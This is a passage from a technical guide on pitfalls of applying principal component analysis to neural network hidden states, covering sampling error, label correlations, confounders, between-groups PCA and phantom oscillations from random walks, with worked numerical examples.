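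Population geneticists have argued for longer about the input mix. Elhaik (2022), in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, examined twelve common uses of PCA with human data and with a model in which colours stand in for populations. He concluded that PCA results can be artifacts of the data and that researchers can easily manipulate them to get a desired outcome. Colours make a good test because each one has three known coordinates, its amounts of red, green and blue.

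A small calculation with pure red (1, 0, 0), green (0, 1, 0) and blue (0, 0, 1) shows the effect of the mix. Any two of these colours are equally far apart.

| Sample | Variance between red and green | Variance between blue and the other two | Position on the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% red, 45% green, 10% blue | 0.45 | 0.135 | Blue lies halfway between red and green |
| 10% red, 10% green, 80% blue | 0.10 | 0.24 | Red and green coincide, far from blue |
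| Equal thirds | 0.33 | 0.33 | No unique first component |

Someone who saw only the first component of the first sample might take blue for a blend of red and green. In the second sample, red and green look identical.

*Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, by the GitHub user dshriner, reworks the colour model and distinguishes rotating the data to uncorrelated axes from discarding some of those axes. The rotation alone preserves every distance. With three colours, two components hold all the variance, so a plot of both always shows the true triangle, however uneven the sample. Discarding a component distorts distances when that component contains a real difference. Suppose a sample has 33% each of red, green and black (0, 0, 0) and only 1% blue. The third component then lies almost exactly along the blue coordinate, and a two-component plot places blue about 0.05 units from black instead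 of 1. The distinction narrows Elhaik's criticism but does not remove it, because nearly every published plot discards components.

A minority group can also determine the first component. *Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean* (Li, Li and Yao, 2026) gives an example in which 15% of the points come from a group with a different mean, and the first component turns almost at right angles to its original direction. The arithmetic is the same as for massive activations. Suppose the data have variance 4 along their main axis and 1 in every other direction, and 15% of the points shift by 6 units at right angles to the main axis. The variance along the direction of the shift becomes 1 + 0.15 × 0.85 × 6², or about 5.6. This exceeds 4, so that direction becomes the first component.

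Li and colleagues prove that, in high dimensions, the original principal directions stay almost unchanged and only their order changes. In the example, the old first component is now the second. Their remedy is to add an artificial shift to the data and run PCA again. Components whose variance changes come from differences between group means, and those whose variance stays stable come from variation within groups. In simulations with 900 dimensions and 1,000 samples, the alignment between the recovered direction and the true one stayed above 95%, while the other methods did little better than a random direction.

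These guarantees assume that the shift points in a random direction unrelated to the data, which may not be true for groups of prompts. The method also did poorly when the dimension was a tenth of the sample size and the shifted group was small. More importantly, the shifted group may be what the study is about. If wrong answers form a cluster away from right ones, a method that removes differences in group means will remove the target. A simpler check is to rebalance the groups, or leave one out, and see whether the axes change.

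### Centring

Without centring, the first direction points roughly from zero towards the mean. In the four-point brain-scan example, it is about one degree from the direction of the mean and accounts for 98% of the total squared length, but it mainly reflects where the cloud of points is. If all the scores on the first component have the same sign, the data usually were not centred.

Researchers can also subtract a separate mean for each group. If they centre the scans from each machine separately, the four points become two at (1.5, 1.5) and two at (−1.5, −1.5), and age accounts for all the variance. This is useful for removing a nuisance such as the scanner when each group has the same mix of targets. If machine A had scanned mostly older people, subtracting its mean would also have removed part of the age difference.

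### Scaling

Without scaling, coordinates with large values count for more. This makes sense if the coordinates share a unit and their sizes affect the next layer. Standardising, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, stops one or two coordinates from dominating. It also raises nearly constant coordinates to the same variance as the rest, so the first component may reflect differences that were tiny in the original vectors.

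Standardising cannot correct a dominant direction that runs diagonally across the coordinates. In the stretched version of the brain-scan example, both hidden units have a variance of 6.25, so standardising divides them by the same number and changes neither the principal axes nor their shares of the variance.

A narrower remedy is to limit only the extreme coordinates. *Latent Performance Profiling* tests clipping the five highest-variance coordinates at three standard deviations from their means before computing the covariance. Clipping keeps all the tokens and coordinates, but the plot then understates the largest differences. Removing those coordinates is more drastic, because the result then describes only the rest of the vector.

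Scaling every vector to length one leaves only differences in direction. This handles massive activations well, but it can erase a target that the network stores in vector length. In the collapsed regression model with one target, inputs whose targets lie 2 and 4 above the mean have the hidden vectors w and 2w, which become the same point after scaling. Every other input above the mean also moves to that point, and every input below the mean moves to the opposite point, so a smooth gradient becomes two clusters.

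Whitening the hidden vectors is unsuitable before PCA because it gives every direction the same variance, so no first component stands out.

### Axes from a reference set

Researchers can fit the axes to the inputs they plot or to a separate reference set. Axes fitted to the plotted inputs show the largest differences among those inputs, but they move when inputs are added, and two plots made this way are hard to compare. Axes fitted to a reference set stay fixed because the researcher saves the mean, any scaling factors and the directions v_k, then applies them unchanged to new vectors.

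*Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system* (2026) standardised hidden states from at most 300,000 training intervals, fitted 64 principal components, and applied the same transformation to data from new groups of people. It used only the training data to choose the two components that best matched the quantities of interest, then kept that pair for the new data. This guards against choosing components that happen to fit the test set.

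Reference axes work poorly when new inputs vary in directions that the reference set hardly covered, because the points then crowd together in the plot although the vectors are far apart. To detect this, one can compare the squared length of each centred vector with the sum of its squared scores on the components in use. If the sum is much smaller, the plot leaves out most of that vector.

Reference axes are also valid only for one fixed network. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous phase discovery*, plot searches through the phases of quantum systems on the first two components of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Their system retrains the autoencoder during the search. Retraining changes the coordinates of the encoded vectors, so vectors belong in one plot only if the same version of the network encoded them all.

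### More dimensions than inputs

PCA estimates directions from a sample, and when the vectors have more coordinates than there are inputs, the estimates can be poor even if every other choice was sound. The standard model for this error has variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is 1 + θ. Let γ = d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of independent inputs. When d and n are both large, PCA detects the special direction only if θ exceeds √γ. Below this threshold, v_1 is almost perpendicular to the true direction. Statisticians call it the BBP threshold after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who described the transition in 2005.

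Above the threshold, the sample variance along v_1 approaches (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ), one of the results in the theorem of Li and colleagues. The angle between v_1 and the true direction follows from this formula. Imagine stretching the data slightly along the true direction, so that the true variance there rises by 1%. Because v_1 is an eigenvector of the sample covariance, the sample variance along it rises by cos² per cent, where cos is the cosine of the angle. Matching this to the slope of the formula gives:

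cos² = (1 − γ/θ²)/(1 + γ/θ)

The table applies it to a layer with d = 4,096 and θ = 4, so the true variance along the special direction is 5.

| Inputs n | γ | Sample variance along v_1 | Cosine with true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20.5 | 30.5 | About 0 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 10.1 | 0.61 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 6.25 | 0.87 |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.98 |

With 1,000 inputs, v_1 is about 53 degrees from the true direction, and the variance along it looks twice as large as it should. With 200 inputs, v_1 is pure noise, and the variance along it looks six times as large as it should.

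The plot can look convincing despite this error. If the target produces the extra variance, scores along the true direction correlate with the target at 0.89, and new inputs' scores along the direction estimated from 1,000 inputs still correlate with it at 0.77. The error has a larger effect on comparisons between v_1 and the readout weights w. Even if w is parallel to the true direction, its cosine with v_1 will be only about 0.61, which a researcher could mistake for partial alignment in the network.

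Real hidden vectors seldom have equal noise in every direction. If most of the variance lies in 30 directions, the error is closer to that of a 30-dimensional problem, so a strongly collapsed regressor needs few inputs. Correlation between inputs increases the number needed. If the target has one value per run, the effective n is closer to the number of runs than to the number of tokens.

### Near-equal variances and stability

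Even with plenty of inputs, two components with similar variances are hard to tell apart. For roughly normal data, sampling error rotates v_1 towards v_2 by a typical angle of σ_1σ_2/(√n(σ_1² − σ_2²)) radians. With 1,000 inputs, this is less than 3 degrees for variances of 2 and 1, but about 19 degrees for variances of 1.1 and 1. With even closer variances, the two components may swap places between samples, so the target moves from the horizontal axis of one plot to the vertical axis of the next. The plane containing both components can still be stable, in which case the claim should be about the plane.

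The bootstrap measures this instability. Researchers draw n inputs from the sample with replacement, recompute the components, and repeat this several hundred times. Each time, they record the cosine between the new v_1 and the original, taking its absolute value because the sign of v_1 is arbitrary. They also compare the new v_1 with the original v_2 to detect swaps. If tokens from the same text are correlated, they have to resample whole texts. Delisle and Tan resampled whole articles to estimate the uncertainty of the correlation between z_1 and vector length.

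When dimensions outnumber inputs, the bootstrap can overstate how reproducible a direction is, because every resample reuses the original inputs and their noise. Comparing estimates from two separate halves of the inputs is a stricter test. In the example with 1,000 inputs and θ = 4, each half has 500 inputs, and the two estimates of v_1 would have a cosine of only about 0.16. A high cosine shows that the direction is reproducible, but a direction due to massive activations would also give a high cosine.

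Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, estimates how many components stand out from noise. The researcher generates random data of the same size as the real data, computes the component variances of both, and keeps only the real components whose variance is larger than that of the random component of the same rank. For hidden vectors, a convenient way to generate the random data is to shuffle each coordinate separately across inputs, which preserves each coordinate's variance but breaks the correlations between coordinates.

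The random comparison is necessary because noise alone produces large components. An older rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every component of standardised data with a variance above 1. With 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 inputs and no structure, the nonzero sample variances range from about 1.05 to 9.1, so the rule would keep all of them. Parallel analysis would keep only the component with variance 10.1, and by a small margin.

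Parallel analysis can also mislead. Shuffling preserves each coordinate's variance, so a component dominated by a single coordinate with enormous variance fails the test. If several extreme coordinates rise together at the same tokens, shuffling breaks their correlation and the component passes. Shuffling also removes any smoothness along a trajectory, so ordered states need a different null baseline. A component that passes may still be unrelated to the target.

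## Comparing component scores with labels and readout weights

To link a component to the target, researchers correlate its scores z_k with the target y or the prediction ŷ, or measure the angle between its direction v_k and the readout weights w. These comparisons can give very different results for the same component. A short calculation shows why for the last layer of a network with a linear readout.

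### The prediction as a sum of components

The principal directions are perpendicular unit vectors that together span the space, so every hidden vector is the mean vector plus its scores times the directions, h = h̄ + Σ z_k v_k. Substituting this into ŷ = w·h + b gives:

ŷ = (w·h̄ + b) + Σ (w·v_k) z_k

The part in brackets is the mean prediction, because every score averages zero. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one component, and w·v_k is the change in the prediction per unit of movement along v_k. Since the scores are uncorrelated, the variances of the terms add up:

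Var(ŷ) = Σ (w·v_k)² σ_k²

Only the k-th term contributes to the covariance between z_k and ŷ, which is (w·v_k) σ_k². Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

corr(z_k, ŷ) = (w·v_k) σ_k / sd(ŷ)

The squares of these correlations sum to 1, so each square is the share of the prediction's variance that comes from one component. The cosine of the angle between v_k and w is (w·v_k)/‖w‖, which does not depend on σ_k.

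The variance and correlation formulas are exact only for the inputs used to compute the axes. On new inputs the scores may be correlated, and the variance then includes cross terms. A researcher who standardised the coordinates before PCA has to multiply each readout weight by its coordinate's standard deviation before comparing the weights with v_k.

### One component with the variance, another with the influence

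Suppose a layer has two components with variances 9 and 0.25, and w·v_k is 0.2 for the first and 2 for the second. The variance of the prediction is 0.2² × 9 + 2² × 0.25 = 1.36, so its standard deviation is 1.17.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance ratio | 97% | 3% |
| Cosine with w | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| Correlation with ŷ | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Share of the prediction's variance | 26% | 74% |

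Component 1 affects the predictions even though its direction is 84 degrees from w. The hidden vectors spread so widely along it that a typical movement of 3 units changes the prediction by 0.6, so a small cosine alone is not a reason to dismiss it. A typical movement along component 2 is only 0.5 units, but it changes the prediction by 1. The readout hardly points towards v_1, which a reader who saw only the correlation of 0.51 could miss. A plot coloured by ŷ would also show a visible gradient along the horizontal axis, although component 2, with only 3% of the variance in the hidden vectors, accounts for three quarters of the variation in the predictions.

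A report also needs the explained variance ratio, because the cosine and the correlation do not determine it. Adding a third component with a variance of 90 and w·v_3 = 0 would leave the cosines and correlations of the existing components unchanged but reduce component 1's share of the variance from 97% to 9%. In a collapsed regressor with one target, where training has aligned w with v_1, all three numbers are close to 1, so it matters little which one is reported. In other networks, readers cannot infer the other two from one.

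The cosine expected by chance also depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.10 would be well above chance even though the directions are nearly perpendicular. Sampling error lowers a cosine that would otherwise be high.

### Nonlinear heads and normalisation

Many networks apply a further function to w·h + b. A two-class classifier typically uses the sigmoid function, which turns this number, called the logit, into a probability and flattens out near 0 and 1. The decomposition then holds for the logit but not for the probability. If a component raises the logit by 1, the probability goes from 0.50 to 0.73 when the logit starts at 0, but only from 0.993 to 0.998 when it starts at 5.

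When several nonlinear layers lie between h and ŷ, there is no single readout vector w. The gradient of ŷ with respect to h can replace w for small changes around one input, but it varies between inputs, so a component may affect ŷ for some inputs and not for others.

When the network normalises h before the readout, a component can affect the prediction even if its w·v_k is zero. Suppose the network divides a vector (p, q) by its length and then reads out the first coordinate, so ŷ = p/√(p² + q²). The readout weights are (1, 0), which is perpendicular to the direction of q. Yet raising q from 1 to 10 while p stays at 1 lowers the prediction from 0.71 to 0.10, because the larger q increases the length that divides p. A component made of massive activations can affect the output in the same way. The simplest solution is to run PCA on the normalised vectors, because the readout is linear in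 them.

With that precaution, the method extends to language models, which have one logit for each possible next token. For example, the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit is a linear function of the normalised vector, and its w is the "yes" row of the readout weights minus the "no" row.

### Predicted values and true values

A component's correlation with the prediction ŷ and its correlation with the target y answer separate questions, about the readout and about the world. They are related through the error e = y − ŷ. If the errors are uncorrelated with the hidden vectors, then:

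corr(z_k, y) = corr(z_k, ŷ) × corr(ŷ, y)

This condition holds when the readout is an ordinary least-squares fit to the same inputs. In the example, if the predictions ŷ and true values y had a correlation of 0.7, the correlations of 0.51 and 0.86 with ŷ would correspond to 0.36 and 0.60 with y.

On new inputs, or with a regularised readout, the readout's errors can correlate with a component. Suppose an age estimator adds three years to every scan from machine A, and both machines scanned people of the same ages. A component that separates the machines will correlate with predicted age but not with true age. Conversely, if the hidden vectors contain information about age that the readout ignores, a component can correlate with true age even though w·v_k is zero. Correlating z_k with the error detects both problems.

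When the target is not an output of the network, the network has no readout for it. For example, a study of whether a language model's hidden vectors reflect the correctness of its answers can correlate z_k with correctness. Such a correlation is evidence that correctness is decodable from the vectors, but the decomposition adds nothing to that evidence.

### Chance and the choice of component

Researchers often compute many components and report the one that matches the target best. With 100 independent inputs and an unrelated target, the correlation with any one component has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The largest absolute correlation among 50 components is typically about 0.25, and it exceeds 0.32 in one case in twenty. Searching 32 layers as well would raise the typical maximum to about 0.35 if the layers were independent. In practice the maximum is somewhat lower because neighbouring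 layers are similar.

When a layer has more dimensions than there are inputs, every target must correlate with at least one component. For example, 100 centred vectors have at most 99 components with any variance. If they have all 99, the squared correlations of those components with any target, including random numbers, add up to 1.

The cleanest protection is to choose the component on one set of inputs and measure its correlation on another. *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system* did this for networks that process the histories of people using a tutoring platform, choosing one of the first 16 components for each of two targets. One target describes whether a learner's recent answers were better or worse than expected, and the other describes whether the learner's study activity addressed the topics that had caused trouble.

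Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, used a search without this separation. They trained artificial agents in a simulated fruit-fly body, without external reward, and compared the agents' hidden states with recordings from real flies. In one region of the fly brain, the difference between left and right activity correlates with turning speed (r = 0.191) and the sum correlates with forward speed (r = 0.429). The researchers looked for a similar pair among the first ten principal components of an agent's recurrent layer. For each of the 45 pairs, they added the absolute correlation between the difference and turning speed to the absolute correlation between the sum and forward speed, then kept the pair with the highest total.

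The agent that matched the flies best was trained with DIAYN, a method that rewards learning distinguishable skills. For this agent, the search returned components 2 and 8, with correlations of 0.153 and 0.413. These figures look close to the fly's, but the same data were used to choose and score the pair. The search also depends on the components' signs, which are arbitrary. Reversing the sign of component 8 swaps the sum and the difference, so another program could give the same pair a different score. Trying both signs, and choosing the pair on some runs and scoring it on others, would remove both problems.

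### Untrained networks as a baseline

As a safeguard, Kutscher and colleagues ran the same search on an agent with random weights. That agent's best pair, components 5 and 10, had correlations of only 0.021 and 0.113, so the trained agent's stronger correlations are unlikely to result from picking the best of 45 pairs.

An untrained network is also a useful baseline because random layers preserve much of the geometry of their inputs. A target that dominates the inputs can therefore dominate the hidden vectors before any training. If older people's scans were darker, for example, an untrained network might show a clear age gradient. Then only the difference between the trained and untrained networks could be due to training.

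The untrained baseline agent moved its own simulated body, so it differed from the trained agent in behaviour as well as weights. Part of the gap between 0.413 and 0.113 could arise because the two agents moved differently. Feeding the trained agent's recorded observations to the untrained network would keep the movements fixed and change only the weights. The comparison also used only one trained and one untrained network, so it does not show how much the correlations vary between training runs.

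### Shuffling the labels

Shuffling gives a baseline for the trained network itself. The procedure has to include the entire search.

1. Choose the statistic before looking at the results, such as the largest |r| among the first 50 components in all 32 layers.
2. Compute it with the real labels.
3. Shuffle the labels across inputs, repeat the whole search, and record the new maximum.
4. Repeat the previous step, say, 999 times.
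5. Count the shuffled maxima that are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

Ordinary PCA ignores the labels, so the components need to be computed only once. Any step that uses the labels, such as selecting inputs by correctness or averaging within classes, has to be repeated after each shuffle. Labels also have to be shuffled in the units in which they vary. If each run is either correct or incorrect, the researcher should shuffle labels across whole runs, because shuffling them across tokens would treat fifty states from one run as fifty independent pieces of evidence.

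A restricted shuffle can test the narrower claim that a model tracks changes within each learner. In the tutoring study, the researchers shuffled the model's two output values among each learner's time points, which destroys the match in time but keeps the differences between learners. The correlations with the two targets fell from 0.884 and 0.991 to 0.66 and 0.61, and they stayed this high because some learners have higher values than others throughout. A full shuffle across learners would have brought them close to zero, and the whole match would have been mistaken for tracking changes over time, although much of it came from stable differences between learners. The real correlations are well above the restricted-shuffle baseline, so the model also followed changes within learners.

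### Confounders

Shuffling shows that a correlation is unlikely to be chance, but it does not show what the component encodes. Common alternatives to the target are length, frequency and group membership. Long answers may be wrong more often, so a component that seems to separate right answers from wrong ones may separate short answers from long ones. Large cities appear more often in text than small ones, so a component that seems to order cities by population may order them by how often their names occur.

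Partial correlation measures the relation between z and y that remains after removing the linear effect of a confounder c from both:

r(z, y | c) = (r_zy − r_zc r_yc) / √((1 − r_zc²)(1 − r_yc²))

Suppose z_1 has a correlation of −0.45 with correctness, and answer length has a correlation of 0.8 with z_1 and −0.5 with correctness. Length alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.40 between z_1 and correctness. The partial correlation controlling for length is −0.05/0.52, or about −0.10, so z_1 carries little linear information about correctness beyond what length provides.

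The tutoring study found such a drop, although it compared two models rather than a component and a label. A neural network and a four-parameter model each predicted how learners' states change on average, and their predictions had a mean correlation of 0.876. Both models approximate the same data, and controlling for that data reduced the correlation to 0.205, so nearly all the agreement came from what each model had in common with the learners.

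A partial correlation fully controls for a confounder only if the confounder is measured accurately. Suppose a component and a city's population each have a correlation of 0.8 with how often the city's name appeared in the model's training data, but are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation is 0.64. If the researcher can only estimate that frequency from another collection of text, and the estimate has a correlation of 0.8 with the true frequency, the partial correlation is still 0.39, although it should be zero. Curved relationships cause similar errors, so it helps to try both the length of a run and its logarithm. Controlling for length can also remove part of the target itself, as can regressing length out of the vectors.

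When runs differ in their average behaviour, it is easy to overlook that a component may only identify the run. Each of the nine DIAYN runs used a single skill for thirty minutes, and the network received that skill as an input. The skills differed widely in how often they turned left or right, so a component that only identified the skill would correlate with turning speed across the pooled runs. Comparison with the untrained agent does not rule this out, because that agent's turning hardly varied from run to run. Subtracting each run's mean from both the component scores and the turning speeds would show whether the component follows turning within a run.

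The same problem affects the study's main test, in which a classifier predicts the direction of a turn from activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier. For real flies, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on left and right turns) was 66.5%. One fly made 543 right turns and 27 left turns, and another made 140 left and 2 right. Always guessing each fly's more common direction would give a balanced accuracy of 61% with no information about the moment of the turn. The researchers pooled the flies and split the data by individual turns, so turns by the same fly appeared in both the training and the test data. It is unknown how much the classifier relied on each fly's more common direction, and testing it on flies left out of training would be a stronger check.

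Kutscher and colleagues controlled for the movement already under way by predicting the turn from current speed alone. This gave 60.5% for the flies and 74.7% for DIAYN, compared with 82.1% from DIAYN's hidden states. For an agent trained with another method, γ-progress, speed alone gave 72.4% and the hidden states gave 60.3%, which might have looked like a modest sign of planning without the control.

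### Axes that depend on the labels

Labels cannot influence the axes in ordinary PCA, but they do in between-groups PCA, where researchers average the hidden vectors in each class and fit PCA to the averages. With two classes, this gives the direction from one class mean to the other, which many studies of language models use as a "truth" or "sentiment" direction.

Bookstein (2019), in *Pathologies of Between-Groups Principal Components Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics*, showed that axes fitted to group means can separate groups that don't really differ. He generated 30 cases with 300 independent random variables, all with mean 0 and variance 1, and divided them arbitrarily into three groups of ten. When he plotted the cases on the two axes fitted to the group means, they formed three tight, completely separate clusters. He repeated the simulation twelve times and got three separate clusters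 every time, at the corners of a nearly equilateral triangle.

The groups separate because small chance differences between their means add up over many variables. The mean of ten cases has a variance of 0.1 in each variable. Over 300 variables, the expected squared distance between two group means is 300 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 60, so the means are about 7.7 units apart. Within a group, the cases spread by only about 1 unit along any axis. The plot's axes point along these chance differences, and the plot leaves out the hundreds of other directions in which the groups overlap.

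For two groups of sizes n_1 and n_2 in d dimensions, the false separation is about √(d(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)) standard deviations. With 4,096 independent dimensions and 100 correct and 100 incorrect runs, this is about 9 standard deviations. Real hidden vectors have correlated coordinates, which reduces this separation. If their variance were spread evenly over only 30 directions, it would be about 0.8 standard deviations, and the groups would overlap but still appear to show a weak effect.

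Unequal group sizes make the problem worse, because the mean of a small group contains more noise and so tends to lie far from the others. Bookstein warns that the method often places the smallest group at the end of an axis, especially if it has fewer than about ten cases. A model that rarely makes mistakes would produce such a small group of errors.

One remedy is to reduce the dimensions with ordinary PCA before computing the group means. *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics* illustrates this with body measurements of 100 males and 100 females, with the females split at random into two groups of 50. The two female groups overlapped completely in ordinary PCA but separated slightly in between-groups PCA. When the researchers first reduced the data to four principal components, the female groups differed less, while the accuracy of distinguishing males from females stayed about the same,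 at 75% compared with 74%. However, the reduction also discards any real difference that lies outside the components kept.

A more general remedy is to compute the axes from one set of cases and plot a different set. In Bookstein's simulation, new cases from the three arbitrary groups would then overlap.

### Probes, partial least squares and principal component regression

PCA finds the directions with the most variance, so a supervised method is a more direct way to find one that varies with the target. Three common supervised methods differ in how much they favour high-variance directions.

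A linear probe chooses weights that minimise the squared prediction error, regardless of how much the representations vary along the resulting direction. Principal component regression computes the components without labels, keeps the first K, and fits the target to their scores. Partial least squares finds the unit vector u that maximises the covariance between the score u·h and the target y. Since this covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, the method favours directions with high variance as well as high correlation with the target. It then removes what the first score explains and repeats the process.

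The two-component example shows the difference. Suppose the target equals the prediction there exactly, and each method may use only one direction.

| Method | Direction, as coordinates along v_1 and v_2 | Share of the target's variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component regression | (1, 0) | 26% |
| Partial least squares | (0.96, 0.27) | 31% |
| Linear probe | (0.10, 0.995) | 100% |

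The first direction from partial least squares is proportional to the covariances of the target with the two scores, which are 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. It therefore lies only 16 degrees from v_1, even though component 2 contributes more to the target. With two directions, all three methods explain the target completely.

In 1982 the statistician Ian Jolliffe warned against assuming that low-variance components are rarely useful in regression, and pointed to published data in which they were among the best predictors. Dropping component 2 in the example would preserve 97% of the variance in the hidden vectors but lose 74% of the variance in the target. Researchers who want to predict the target should therefore choose K by prediction accuracy on held-out data, not by cumulative explained variance.

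There is still reason to favour large components, because their regression coefficients can be estimated more precisely. The standard error of the coefficient on component k is proportional to 1/(σ_k √n), so in the example it is six times larger for component 2 than for component 1. In real layers, the coefficients of the smallest components can be almost pure noise. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, is a compromise that shrinks the coefficients of small components most without discarding any of them.

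All three methods need held-out data because they use the labels. With more dimensions than inputs, an unpenalised probe can usually fit any labels perfectly. Partial least squares carries nearly the same risk. Bookstein notes that when the labels are groups, it is algebraically the same as between-groups PCA, and it separated his random groups just as cleanly. For a continuous target and pure noise, the first score correlates with the target at about √(γ/(1 + γ)) on the data used for fitting, where γ = d/n. With 100 inputs and 4,096 independent dimensions, that is 0.99.

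In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), Heinzerling and Inui used partial least squares to find low-dimensional subspaces that predict numeric properties of entities, such as a person's year of birth. They then edited the hidden vectors to test whether the models use these subspaces. Because they fitted the directions to the property's values, their results show that the property can be decoded from a few directions, but not that these directions hold much of the variance.

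The tutoring study compared unsupervised and supervised methods on the same networks. Its supervised method was canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of hidden units that correlate best with combinations of the targets. The table gives averages over six training runs, measured on learners outside the training data. The component in the second column was chosen to represent study alignment, the target that describes whether learners worked on their weak topics.

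| Training objective | Chosen component and study alignment | First canonical correlation | Second canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future events and both targets | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Future events only | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Correctness of answers only | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

For either target, some linear combination of hidden units has a correlation at least as high as the second canonical correlation. In the network trained only on correctness, this means that some combination would have a correlation of at least about 0.81 with study alignment, whereas the component chosen from the first 16 reached only 0.29. A plot of that component would suggest that the network barely represented what its learners were studying.

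## Trajectories, and the curves PCA produces by itself

Each hidden vector in a single run usually lies close to the one before it. PCA turns such data into smooth waves, even if the run has no direction, cycle or stages. The simplest case is a random walk. Maxwell Shinn called these waves phantom oscillations in a 2023 paper on neuroscience data. Plotted against each other, they form arches and loops that look like a process unfolding.

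### PCA of a random walk

A random walk adds an independent random step to the current state each time, so h_t = h_{t−1} + ξ_t, where ξ_t has mean zero. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* describes it as the null hypothesis for any ordered data with memory. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the principal components of a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps. A short version of the argument has five steps.

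1. In so many dimensions, independent steps are nearly perpendicular to one another and nearly equal in length. Set that length to 1. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between the states at steps s and t is then |s − t|.
2. Write the scores on component k in order, from step 1 to step T. This list is an eigenvector of the T × T matrix G, whose entries are the dot products between centred states.
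3. The differences between neighbouring states are the steps, and the dot product of any two different steps is zero. It follows that G is the inverse, for lists that sum to zero, of the matrix that takes second differences. That matrix replaces each entry x_t with 2x_t − x_{t−1} − x_{t+1}.
4. Taking second differences of the wave cos(πkt/T) gives almost the same wave, multiplied by (πk/T)². Its inverse G therefore multiplies the wave by T²/(πk)². The waves are the eigenvectors, so z_k follows cos(πkt/T).
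5. The variances are proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the explained variance ratio of component k is 6/(π²k²).

The first three principal components of the random walk account for 61%, 15% and 7% of its variance, and the first twelve account for 95%. Yet the walk has no preferred direction, and every step is at right angles to all the others. If the 1,000 states of a walk in 10,000 dimensions were instead independent random points, the first component would account for less than 0.2% of the variance.

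The shapes in the plots follow from the waves. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabolic arch. Plotting components 2 and 3 gives a curve that crosses itself, so the run seems to return at five sixths of its length to where it was at one sixth. This happens only because the plot leaves out component 1. In the full space, those two states are 82% as far apart as the first and last states. Such plots of one wave against another are called Lissajous curves. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* reports that a 2016 study of training paths found them without an easy explanation.

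The result requires only that the steps have mean zero and a finite covariance whose rank is much larger than the number of steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found close agreement with the result. With only 1,000 dimensions and uneven noise, the curves were rougher but had the same shapes.

A steady drift strengthens the first component. The displacement due to drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, while the displacement due to random movement typically grows only in proportion to √T, so even a weak drift eventually dominates. If the drift in each step is one tenth as long as the random part, it accounts for 83% of the total variance after 1,000 steps.

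A pull back towards a centre has the opposite effect. Suppose each step first shrinks the state's distance from the centre by a fraction α. Over 1,000 steps, the plots are almost the same as a random walk's when α = 0.0001, but the curves are unrecognisable when α = 0.1. With a strong pull, each state depends very little on states more than a few steps earlier, so the states are close to independent.

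The original comparison used the weights of networks during training, not hidden vectors. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, the variances of the principal components matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger, as it would be for a random walk with drift. The mathematics applies to any ordered list of vectors, including the hidden states of a language model as it generates text.

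### Labels that follow the clock

The first component of a long random walk is half a cosine wave, which is nearly a straight line. If u = t/T goes from 0 to 1, the covariance between cos(πu) and u is −2/π². Dividing by their standard deviations, 1/√2 and 1/√12, gives a correlation of −4√6/π², or 0.993 in absolute value. Any label that rises at a constant rate along the run has the same correlation with z_1. In a model's written solution, such labels could include the number of tokens so far, the share of the solution completed and the model's growing confidence.

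Other simple patterns also match a component closely.

| Label over the run | Matching component | Size of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 1 | 0.993 |
| Rises with the square of the step number | 1 | 0.96 |
| Switches from 0 to 1 halfway | 1 | 0.90 |
| Rises to a peak halfway, then falls (a parabola) | 2 | 0.96 |

A researcher who colours the arch by confidence will therefore see a clean gradient from one end to the other. If uncertainty peaks in the middle of the run, the second axis will appear to represent it. Both patterns can appear even if the walk contains no information about confidence or uncertainty.

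Even labels without a trend can correlate strongly with z_1 by chance. The statistician Udny Yule warned in 1926 that unrelated time series often have large "nonsense" correlations. If the label is a random walk independent of the hidden states, its typical (root-mean-square) correlation with z_1 is about 0.66. Someone who treated 1,000 steps as independent observations would expect a typical chance correlation of only 0.03.

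### Horseshoes, genetic maps and shifted signals

The derivation assumes only that the squared distance between two states is proportional to their separation in some order, which need not be time. Curves like these appear whenever similarity decreases with separation. Archaeologists, ecologists and psychologists have known them for decades under names such as the horseshoe and the Guttman effect.

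*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) analysed the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005. It used multidimensional scaling, which places points on a map so that the distances between them match a table of dissimilarities. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party, and PCA of the votes themselves gave a similar picture.

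They explain this with a single left-right order. In their model, the members stand at equal intervals on a line from 0 to 1, and each bill has a random cut-point that divides the yes votes from the no votes. Two members disagree on a bill only if its cut-point falls between them, so the number of disagreements is proportional to their separation on the line. For yes-no votes, the squared distance between two voting records is proportional to the number of disagreements, and therefore also to the separation. The same is true of positions in a random walk, so PCA of the model's votes gives the same cosine waves.

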